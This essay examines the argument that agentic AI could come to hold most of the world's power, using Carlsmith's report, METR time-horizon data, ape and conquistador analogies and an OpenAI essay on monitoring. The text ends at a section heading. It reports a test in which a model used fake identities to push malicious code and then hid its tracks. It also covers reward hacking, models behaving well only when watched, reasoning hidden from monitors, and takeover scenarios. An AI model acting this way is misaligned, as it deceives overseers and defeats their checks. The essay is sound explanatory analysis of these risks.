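# Advanced AI as a New Kind of Agent: Could Non-Human Minds with Goals Come to Hold Most of the World's Power?

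## The claim, and how an agent differs from a tool

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. The best-known recent systems are language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Most people first used them as chatbots. A person typed a question, the program replied, and the person decided what to do with the reply. Companies have since connected these models to web browsers, files and other software, so they can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some researchers, historians and AI company leaders conclude that AI is unlike any earlier technology because it acts on its own. They expect humanity to share the world with non-human agents, which could end up holding most of the world's power.

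The argument runs in five steps:

1. AI systems are becoming agents: they pursue goals, make plans and carry them out.
2. Their minds and goals may differ greatly from human ones.
3. They will be numerous and capable.
4. Agents of this kind tend to gain power.
5. So they could come to hold most of the world's power.

No single piece of evidence bears on all five steps. Step 1 depends on what current systems do. Its opponents argue that AI is a normal technology or that companies can build it to remain a tool. An essay on alien minds by OpenAI's chief scientist concerns step 2, and estimates of how many AI agents the world's chips can run at once concern step 3. A formal model of power-seeking tests step 4. AI-run businesses provide a more everyday test of it, in which power means money and legal rights. Nobody can test step 5 directly. The nearest things to evidence are two historical comparisons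 (humans with apes, and conquistadors with the empires they conquered) and a scenario in which humans lose control gradually, without any seizure of power.

A person can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion, because four premises at 80% each give the route as a whole only a 41% chance. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated probabilities for a stricter version of the argument. His version has six premises and a worse outcome, in which AI systems with bad objectives permanently disempower more or less all of humanity by 2070. He gave about 65% to the first premise, that building such systems becomes possible and affordable in time. He gave the whole chain about 5%, then raised that to over 10% in May 2022. The five-step claim is weaker than his, since AI agents could hold most of the world's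 power without a catastrophe.

### Agents, goals and power

An agent is a system that has goals, forms a picture of its situation, and chooses and carries out actions to reach those goals. A tool is something whose user decides what it is for and how to use it. Ordinary speech blurs this distinction, as when people say that a microwave is trying to warm the soup. Carlsmith prefers to talk about planning because hardly anyone says that a microwave is planning to do so.

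He counts a system as an agentic planner if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and relies on a model of the world to do so. Such a system represents which of its possible actions would lead to which outcomes, then picks actions whose outcomes score well by some set of criteria. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Jerking a hand away from a hot stove looks more like a reflex. The Go-playing program AlphaGo qualifies, and so, as far as he can tell, do various self-driving cars. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. Neither does a language model that only writes out an excellent business plan on request, because it does not use the plan to choose its own actions.

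This definition does not require consciousness. Carlsmith leaves open what goes on inside the system, as long as an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it plans. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for agency. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) describes a standard view on which mental states, such as beliefs and desires, must cause an agent's actions. The rival functionalist view holds that agency comes in degrees, the lowest of which requires only that a system and its surroundings act on each other. Barandiaran and Almendros set a strict standard, tying agency to the way living things maintain themselves, and conclude that current language models are not agents at all.

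Corporations are a useful test case because they are familiar and few people think they have feelings. A corporation owns property, signs contracts and goes to court in its own name. The philosopher Christian List argues that firms and states really are agents, and that nobody can make sense of their behaviour otherwise. Manuel Velasquez disagrees. He argues that only a company's members have real intentions, because only they have conscious minds, and that the company itself has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. As-if intentions are enough for a question about power, because a company that behaves exactly as if it wanted to buy up a town's housing has the same effect on tenants whether or not its intentions are real.

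A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach something else, as a person saving for a house wants money. Power is whatever helps an agent reach a wide range of goals: money, computing capacity, legal rights, influence, force. Carlsmith defines it in nearly the same way, as the sort of thing that is useful to many different agents with many different objectives in a given environment. This suggests why step 4 might hold, since an agent could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as gaining power. The agent would also have to understand what power is good for, which Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a human can, what would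 happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks this awareness because it models only the game of Go.

### The plough, the cash machine and the bomb

In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) compares AI with inventions that transformed earlier societies. The plough let each person produce far more food, which freed others to take up metalwork, writing and government. The steam engine did something similar for manufacturing and transport. In both cases, growth still depended on human labour, and humans chose which field to plough and what the engine should drive.

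The cash machine is an odder case because it hardly amplifies anybody. It does one small part of a bank clerk's job, and the clerks moved on to other tasks. It works unattended all night, yet it is plainly a tool, because the bank decided in advance what it would do with each card and request. Working alone is therefore not enough to make something an agent. Qureshi then imagines a cash machine that also manages the bank's IT systems, contributes to company strategy and gives customers tailored financial advice, mostly without help and for less than the staff cost. At some point as these abilities are added, the machine starts choosing between actions that nobody listed beforehand.

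The historian Yuval Noah Harari counts even the atom bomb as a tool, despite its destructive power. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, he pointed out that the inventors of a bomb still decide which cities to bomb, just as the inventors of a printing press decide what to print. He argued that with AI, the machine begins to make those choices. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he made the same point more simply. A person holding a knife decides whether to make a salad or to murder someone, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" which to do, according to the transcript in dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

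Carlsmith explains that when something goes wrong, an agent could be harder to contain than a tool. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to resist the cleanup. Pathogens and computer viruses are more like agents because they spread by copying themselves, but they cannot anticipate a quarantine. A capable agent whose goals conflicted with its makers' might anticipate a quarantine and try to get around it.

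Harari overstates how new non-human agents are. Humans have long lived with some, such as dogs, and Carlsmith notes that animal breeders already create new ones. Those animals can't plan, learn or communicate nearly as well as humans, so the new thing would be an agent with abilities at or above the human level. The knife analogy also slightly misrepresents current AI agents by suggesting that they pick their own goals. The person who sets an agent to work usually chooses the goal and leaves the means open.

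### One task from start to finish

If a shop's monthly sales report comes out blank, the manager might ask an AI agent to find out why and fix it. The agent consists of a language model, which only reads and writes text, and a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools and manages the loop between them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes the same arrangement for METR's own evaluations.

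The scaffold passes the model the manager's instruction and a list of the tools it may use. The model writes a short plan (find the program that builds the report, run it, look for errors) and then a command to search the shop's files. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the model's input text. The model now has the program's name and writes a command to run it. This returns an error because the till's software changed its date format at the start of the month, and the program cannot read the new dates. The model writes a correction. This time the report fills up, but the total is far too high because the till stored some sales twice, once in each format. The first plan did not allow for duplicates, so the model writes a new one, removes them, checks the total against the till and reports that the job is done.

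This meets Carlsmith's standard. The model has a goal and a picture of the situation (the growing record of commands and results), and it chooses different actions when that picture changes. Nobody told it to look for duplicates, but the manager did set the goal, and the loop stops once the report is right. Carlsmith allows that a system can be a planner when it has a task and still have no continuing objectives when it has none.

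The model, however, chose the instrumental goals itself, and such goals can be more serious than deleting duplicates. Fourie recounts a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute about a cyber-security test of Mythos 5, then an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic. To reach its goal, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats the episode as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals that no one had programmed. It is one incident in a test, but it makes the fact that the user supplies the goal less reassuring, because a model may choose harmful means to reach it.

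The agent also does not always pursue the goal that the user had in mind. METR checks its test runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task. In the shop, an agent might loosen the check on the total until any number passes. It would still be pursuing a goal, but the manager would get a wrong report.

### How hard a task an agent can finish

A competent stranger might need an hour to repair that report. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, turned estimates of this kind into a measure of AI ability, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, with six runs at each. For every agent METR fits a logistic curve, which in terms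 of human time amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β were 1, the chance of success on a task three times as long as the horizon would be one in four.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, on METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. METR warned in May that its existing set of tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours, so longer ones were needed. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take humans far longer and found that some abilities were still improving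 exponentially.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. METR explicitly rejects reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so a long-serving employee might need much less time. The 50% success rate is also an average of uneven results. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours and always failed on another third.

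Outside analysts have also tested the measure, and found the trend more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour estimate could mean anything from about 7 hours to 37. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly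 discounts the early part of the curve, since the recent doublings come from tasks longer than 30 minutes.

The larger doubt is whether the results hold for other kinds of task. Companies train models heavily on work that a computer can mark, and METR's best results come from such work. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times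 as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam objects more to the extrapolation than to the measurement, and METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. But the activities that bring power, such as running a company or winning over a legislature, look much more like messy office work than like fixing a program with a test to check the result.

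## Two comparisons: humans and apes, conquistadors and empires

No non-human agent has ever overtaken humanity, so people who expect it to happen usually turn to one of two precedents. One is humans' control over what happens to every other ape. The other is the early 1500s, when forces of a few hundred Spanish or Portuguese soldiers defeated far larger states.

### The second species argument

A gorilla is much stronger than a person, yet the number of gorillas alive in 2100 will depend mostly on what people do with the forests of central Africa. The usual explanation is that people are cleverer. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page by Katja Grace and two colleagues ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), turns that explanation into an argument about machines:

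1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their greater cognitive abilities. When people and animals want the same land, people tend to get it.
2. If a "species" with greater cognitive abilities than ours appeared, humans would lose control over the future, which would then lose most of its value.
3. AI will overtake humans in cognitive ability.

Premise 2 combines two predictions, and one could come true without the other, because humans could lose control to machines that ran things well. The five-step claim depends only on the loss of control.

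This fear dates back to the early days of computing. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Less than a decade later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans would not be able to stop them.

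The comparison with animals came later, and AI Impacts has collected several versions of it. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why chimpanzees had never "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they certainly had reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent (one far beyond human ability) would do this even better. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

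Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave a more careful version in 2020. His argument relied on the prediction that AI would become better than people at the kinds of task people use to maintain control, rather than on intelligence in general. If AI systems did not want to obey, he said, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, set a similar condition in a blog post, writing that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He thought the best case was probably for humans to merge with AI.

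Carlsmith's long report breaks the case for AI risk into six premises, but when he has only two sentences to make the case, he uses the comparison between humans and apes: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans". He likes the comparison as a prompt for intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

### Three warnings in September 2026

The image reached a much wider public in September 2026, when three people with careers in the industry used it within five days. Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, appeared on American television on 13 September (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026). He said that people had compared superintelligence to summoning an alien species, according to Jagran's Hindi-language report *'हम किसी एलियन को बुलावा दे रहे'* (2026). He found the idea of a mind that nobody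 fully understands frightening even without a specific account of how things would go wrong.

Josh Engels left the Google DeepMind safety team that works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and moved to METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. On leaving, he warned of "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). *ИИ может стать новым видом, который человек не сможет контролировать* (Лаврентьева, 2026), an article on the Russian news site Vesti, reports on his BBC interview. He said that AI is in a sense better understood as a second species, to which people are giving life, than as a technology. He added that such a species might have many ways to gradually strip humanity of its influence.

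Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, used the same image for a narrower warning. *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he told the BBC any firm which lets an AI system set its own goals and hold its own wealth is "essentially seeding a new silicon species". Such a species, he warned, would compete with people for resources however much it loved them. That same week he published an essay attacking Anthropic for training its model Claude to seem like a person with values and desires. *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (Euronews, 2026) summarises his worry as technology that becomes impossible to control. But he also wrote that AIs have no innate preferences or underlying motivations. Unlike Engels, who applies the image to where AI as a whole is heading, Suleyman applies it to a product that companies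 could refuse to build.

The science writer Philip Ball objects to this whole way of talking in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), which describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. All three speakers do come from that industry, and Suleyman was criticising a competitor. That is a fair reason to be wary of their emphasis, but it doesn't settle whether the premises are true.

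### Is cleverness what put humans in charge?

Premise 1 looks weaker when we consider other animals. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but that it isn't clear they dominate moths in any sense. The animal kingdom has no ranking in which cleverer species dominate the others, as we would expect if intelligence brought power in general.

A defender could answer that intelligence brings power only above some threshold, where a species can invent weapons, plant crops and teach its young what the last generation learned. Elephants are clever, but on this view they fall far below the threshold. This is plausible, but only one living species has passed the threshold, so premise 1 is no longer a general rule and rests on a single example. Humans differ from other animals not only in intelligence but also in their language, their hands and their habit of cooperating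 with strangers, and one example cannot show which of these differences gave humans their power.

"Cognitive abilities" is also a very broad term. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but that gives it no power. Similarly, current AI agents can finish software tasks that would take a person many hours, yet they still fall short of what Epoch AI expects of its own staff. Ngo's wording handles this objection better than the original because it covers only the abilities by which people keep control. Those presumably include strategy, persuasion, organisation and the invention of new technology. A machine that led in everything except persuasion might or might not gain much power, and we can't tell which from the history of apes.

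The strongest objection to the comparison with apes is that human dominance may come less from individual brains than from culture, meaning people's ability to communicate and to store what they know in stories, books and tools. A clever person who grew up alone in a forest would not dominate the other animals there. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while farming is only about 12,000 years old. For most of the time in between, people with much the same brains as ours lived in small bands and were no great threat to gorillas.

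If that's right, a single machine would not gain power through brilliance alone. It would also need tools, information and the cooperation of others. But AI systems have a head start over a child, because language models learn from an enormous stock of human writing before anyone uses them. They may also develop something like a society. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that the major transitions in life on Earth, from multicellular bodies to cultural evolution, were highly social. They think AGI may arrive in the same way, as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. On this view, AI would become powerful through culture, so the objection to premise 1 supports the conclusion.

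But culture also helps humans. They will still have their laboratories, courts and armies after AI systems have read about them. Gorillas had no such institutions when humans started clearing the forests, so they could not notice a trend, discuss it and change the rules.

Apes also didn't design humans, whereas AI companies choose what their systems learn from, test them before release and can withdraw the ones that misbehave. The closest precedent is the dog. People bred dogs from wolves over thousands of years, kept the animals that suited them, and ended up with a species that mostly does what they want. Anyone who takes the dog as the model will find the gorilla comparison too pessimistic.

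The design objection is strong as long as designers understand what they are making and can check the result, and it weakens as that gets harder. The breeders were cleverer than the wolves and could see how each litter turned out. A company that trains a system more capable than its own staff has a harder job, since the system may recognise when it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Developers already get behaviour they did not ask for, such as the Anthropic model that invented false identities to get malicious code approved. Carlsmith's joke about chimpanzees who invent humans makes the same point, since having invented them does not save the chimpanzees.

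### Living beside something stronger

Becoming the weaker species might not be a disaster for humans. Brennan-Marquez argues that agents with conflicting goals, both in nature and among human groups, usually settle into one of three stable arrangements, none of them catastrophic.

In mutualism, both sides gain. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Humans could wipe out bees but look after them because bees pollinate crops.

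Humans and jellyfish avoid each other. Each can hurt the other, and it is easier for a diver to swim somewhere else than to fight the jellyfish. Rival criminal gangs often avoid all-out conflict too. They fight, sometimes viciously, but rarely until one destroys the other, because a desperate enemy can do a lot of harm.

Indifference is the most common relationship between species. People ignore most plankton, for example, and the plankton survive. Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference can kill, as it has killed many rainforest species whose habitat people wanted for something else, but thinks these cases are a small share of relationships between species.

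All of these examples come from a world without superintelligence. Brennan-Marquez replies that greater ability makes destruction cheaper but makes cooperation and avoidance cheaper too, so a large gap in ability gives no reason to expect the worst. A little algebra helps to test this. Suppose that a stronger party wants something that a weaker party holds. Let F be the cost of taking it by force, including any retaliation, and let A be the cost of getting the same thing elsewhere or going without. Force is the cheaper choice when

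F < A

The reply is right that greater ability lowers both F and A, and that we can't tell from this alone which will be smaller. But much of F is the other side's resistance, which shrinks towards nothing as the gap in ability widens. A doesn't shrink in the same way when the resource is scarce. The managers of a palm oil company can't grow oil palms without land, however clever they are. So a wide enough gap favours force when resources are scarce. It may not when they are plentiful, and an AI system that could get its energy from somewhere people don't live might well leave them alone.

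Mutualism has a different problem. It lasts only while the weaker side supplies something hard to replace. Brennan-Marquez borrows a point from Grace, who asks why humans never trade with ants. Ants could do useful jobs, such as working in spaces too small for people, but nobody can explain the job to an ant. Humans and AI systems can talk to each other, so they could strike bargains that no other pair of species has managed. A critic might worry more about the example of horses, which had jobs and then lost them. The United States had more than 20 million horses around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, because engines did the work more cheaply. Demand for human labour could fall in the same way if AI can do everything that people would offer in exchange.

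The bigger limitation is that the three arrangements are about survival and welfare, while the five-step claim is about power. Bees benefit from humans but have no say in where orchards are planted. Brennan-Marquez allows that AI might domesticate people and suggests that they might flourish, as pet cats do. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in September 2026 of much the same future, in which humanity could become a protected curiosity, like animals in a zoo. The two disagree about how bad this would be, but in both versions humans have lost control. The taxonomy is therefore a good reply to predictions of extinction, but it barely addresses the prediction that humans will lose power.

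### Three conquests

The ape comparison depends on a very large gap in ability. Kokotajlo has also made a comparison in which the gap was small, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). The winners and losers in that comparison are all human, with the same kind of brain, and the winners start with almost nothing. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and he took his summaries from Wikipedia.

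Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He meant to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people, over 200,000 of them in the capital, Tenochtitlán. He destroyed his ships so his men could not retreat. On the march inland he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received Cortés in the capital. Cortés then took the emperor hostage in his own palace and tried to govern through him.

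Cortés's expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men guarding the emperor, marched back to the coast, beat the newcomers in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. By July 1520 the city had risen against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city ready to rebel against the Aztecs, and smallpox swept through the country. When the final assault began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 allied native warriors, against an Aztec army of 80,000 to 300,000. His side won, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with the allies and took control of the whole region.

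Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with even fewer men, 168, while the empire was suffering from a civil war and a plague. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him at their meeting and took him hostage. For months he gave orders through his prisoner. Then he murdered the emperor, allied himself with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. Manco Inca, one of the puppet rulers the Spanish installed, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital. The Spanish also fought a civil war among themselves and did not gain complete control until 1572.

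Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, is the least famous of the three and in some ways the most useful example. In 1506, only eight years after Europeans first sailed to the Indian Ocean, he helped his king plan to seize strategic ports around it. The ocean carried most of the world's trade. Afonso usually had about a thousand soldiers and faced states much richer and more populous than Portugal. Some of them had more cannons than he did, although Kokotajlo thinks Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better made. Afonso did not benefit from plague or civil war. According to Kokotajlo, he had carried out the plan by 1513.

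All three had better weapons, but Kokotajlo doubts that these were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, would not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts along the African coast for more than a century. The people they attacked had never dealt with anything like them.

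He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with a tiny share of its resources, a modest edge in technology and cunning, and very little prior knowledge of the place, even while the force's leaders are fighting each other. He therefore considers a small AI takeover less implausible than people tend to assume. Better software for drones, hacking, intelligence work and propaganda might be enough, without any miraculous inventions. He imagines a conflict between two groups of humans rather than between humans and robots. One group, which has AI advisers, defeats the other, and the advisers then turn out to be in charge.

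### Disease, allies and failed expeditions

Readers immediately raised disease as an objection. Kokotajlo credits Matthew Barnett, among others, with the point, and for a time he added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." After reading three long history books, he withdrew the caveat and declared his original claims correct, but he should have kept it, at least for the Americas.

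Smallpox came from Europe, and people in the Americas had no immunity to it. Estimates of the share of Incas it killed range from 60% to 90%. It probably also caused the civil war, because it killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir around 1526 and left two other sons to fight over the throne. The historian Alfred Crosby and the geographer Jared Diamond both put disease near the centre of their explanations of how Europeans came to rule the Americas. The timing in Mexico fits this explanation, since Cortés suffered his worst defeat in the summer of 1520, shortly before the epidemic reached the capital, and took the city the following year.

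A defender of the comparison can grant all of this and still argue that disease doesn't fully explain the conquest. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlán could call on, so even if disease removed 90% of his enemies, they would still outnumber his men by a hundred to one. But this assumes that a state which loses 90% of its people keeps 10% of its strength. Such a state also loses commanders, messengers and farmers, and the survivors may be ill or starving, so it might not be able to fight at all.

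Africa offers a rough check. Europeans had guns and ocean-going ships there too, but malaria killed them in large numbers. For about four hundred years, their modest edge in weapons and cunning got them little further than the coast, and they conquered most of the interior only in the late nineteenth century, with the help of quinine. This shows that such an edge needed favourable conditions, though not that it was worthless, since disease may have cancelled it out.

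Afonso's case is the best answer to the disease objection, because he won without the help of an epidemic. But he also attempted less. He wanted ports, which a commander with good ships can take and hold without governing the country behind them.

Local allies complicate the comparison more than disease does. On the figures above, Spaniards made up only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlán. The historian Matthew Restall counts the belief that white conquistadors won these wars by themselves among the myths of the conquest. A Tlaxcalan might well have described the campaign as a war between Mexican cities in which one side recruited some useful foreigners. Alliances alone don't explain why the Spaniards ended up in power. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Spanish factions off against each other in the same way, and answers that cunning explains part of it, "but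 mostly other things". That leaves a large gap in the theory, because an AI system would have to end up in power too.

The examples may also be skewed because people tend to remember the expeditions that succeeded. Kokotajlo had not heard of Afonso until the morning he wrote the piece. He guessed from the other two cases that a third must exist, then searched for one and found Afonso. This is better than picking three famous victories with hindsight, but he was still looking for a victory. Some failures are easy to find, though he argues that the conquistadors did not have many. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés had beaten on the coast in 1520, led his own expedition to Florida in 1528. About 300 men marched inland, and four eventually reached Mexico. Afonso attacked Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513 and failed to take it.

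With these corrections, the cases support the narrower conclusion that a small group with a modest edge can sometimes prevail over an already divided society if many people in that society help the group. This condition is not hard to meet, because today's governments and companies compete hard with one another, and many would accept help from a capable AI system against their rivals. The objections weaken Kokotajlo's headline claim about small forces more than they weaken his picture of humans with AI advisers.

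However, AI systems would lack one advantage that Cortés had. He could destroy his ships because his men could live on Mexican food and water. An AI agent runs on chips in a data centre, where people control the electricity and can inspect much of what it does. It would need to win over those people or find computers elsewhere before it could break with its makers.

### What the winners wanted

The conquests also fit the view that humans owe their dominance over apes to culture more than to individual brains. Spaniards and Aztecs did not differ in natural intelligence. The Spaniards' advantage came from steel, horses, ships and experience, all of which people had built up and handed on. So an AI system might not need to be much cleverer than people to gain power over them, if it had better tools and knew how to use them.

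The ape comparison is most useful for step 5 of the claim, that AI agents could come to hold most of the world's power. It shows that one species can end up controlling the fate of others without planning to, as humans did with gorillas. The conquests lend some support to step 4, that such agents tend to gain power, by showing that a group can gain power despite a lack of land, money and soldiers at the start. Both comparisons assume that capable AI agents will exist, and that assumption needs evidence about AI.

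Neither comparison addresses step 2, which concerns what AI minds and goals will be like. Goals affect the outcome as much as weapons do, since Cortés and his 500 men would not have threatened Tenochtitlán if they had wanted only to fish off the coast of Yucatán. Cortés wanted gold and a title, and the humans who displaced other apes wanted farmland, timber and meat. Those goals came from human bodies and societies. An AI system gets its goals from training, and neither comparison shows what goals training produces.

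## An OpenAI essay on alien minds, and how unlike us AI systems are

Jakub Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) warns that training produces an intellect nobody fully understands. He recalls a night in mid-2023 that he and a colleague spent at the office after an early success in training models to reason step by step. They were preoccupied with the "sobering fact" that they would live to see machines much smarter than themselves. Harari has also called AI an "alien intelligence", but Pachocki is writing about systems that his own colleagues build.

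### Grown more than designed

The company that makes a language model chooses the size of the network, the text it will learn from and how to score its output. A computer then shows the network a piece of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the right word likelier. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. Later the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and further adjustments strengthen whatever led to good marks, a stage researchers call reinforcement learning. An engineer who designs a bridge decides what every beam is for, but nobody picks the model's individual numbers or knows what most of them do.

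That is what Pachocki means when he writes that AI is "grown more than designed". He compares studying a trained model to neuroscience, where researchers can explain small mechanisms but not how the whole works. He regards OpenAI's large training runs as experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

This is why a model can be competent without reasoning as a human does. Training adjusts a model according to its answers, and very different procedures can lead to the same answer. A pupil who understands long division and a pupil who has found a trick that works on every question in the textbook will both get full marks. Similarly, several different motives could make a model behave well in every situation in training but lead it to act differently in a new one. Pachocki concludes that people cannot assume that machine intelligence follows human principles, or that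 it extends them to new cases as a person would.

Pachocki separates two possible aims of training. Goal alignment means the system tries to do the task in front of it. Value alignment means it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them, even when its instructions are unclear or someone is trying to mislead it. An agent that repairs a shop's sales report shows goal alignment. If it finds the staff's private messages along the way and leaves them alone without being told to, that looks more like value alignment. Pachocki thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, and he wants it to hold whether or not a system believes people are watching.

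Companies have two main ways to train for it, and he finds a weakness in each. They can reward good conduct while a model practises its tasks, usually with another AI system as the judge. This works well on average but depends heavily on which situations the training covered. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI's agents did not manipulate people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. Companies can also draw on the well-behaved characters in the text a model learns from, for example by adding documents that encourage good behaviour. Enough training on very hard objectives can undo this, because the model may learn to distort its decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

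Nobody has a good theory of how training carries over to new situations, so Pachocki relies heavily on monitoring. OpenAI's main method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish that text, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But the method is getting weaker, partly because an agent's reasoning is now mixed with its messages to people and other programs, which the company often has to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing anything down.

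Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". This claim is more about the next few years than about today's products, and he considers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He hopes laboratories will slow down voluntarily until the industry has common safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

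OpenAI is an awkward source for this warning. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company described how AI is speeding up its research over the same holiday weekend. Mowshowitz (2026), in a reply also called *An Alien Mind*, praised the essay but objected that OpenAI isn't trying to steer away from AI that improves itself. Pachocki acknowledges that he focuses research on self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and adds that this doesn't make it the right choice for the field. These mixed motives might bias his policy advice, but they give less reason to doubt his account of monitoring, because a competitor reports the same trend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting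 its reasoning into words.

The claim that AI systems are alien because they are "grown" needs more support. Parents don't design their children's brains either, and the children turn out human. Pachocki gives a good reason not to assume that AI systems are like us, but how unlike us they are remains open. "Alien" could mean that a model works by strange processes, has a strange mix of abilities, or has strange goals. A chess program works by very strange processes but has the same goal as any human player, so evidence of one kind of strangeness is only weak evidence of the others.

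### How a model adds 36 and 59

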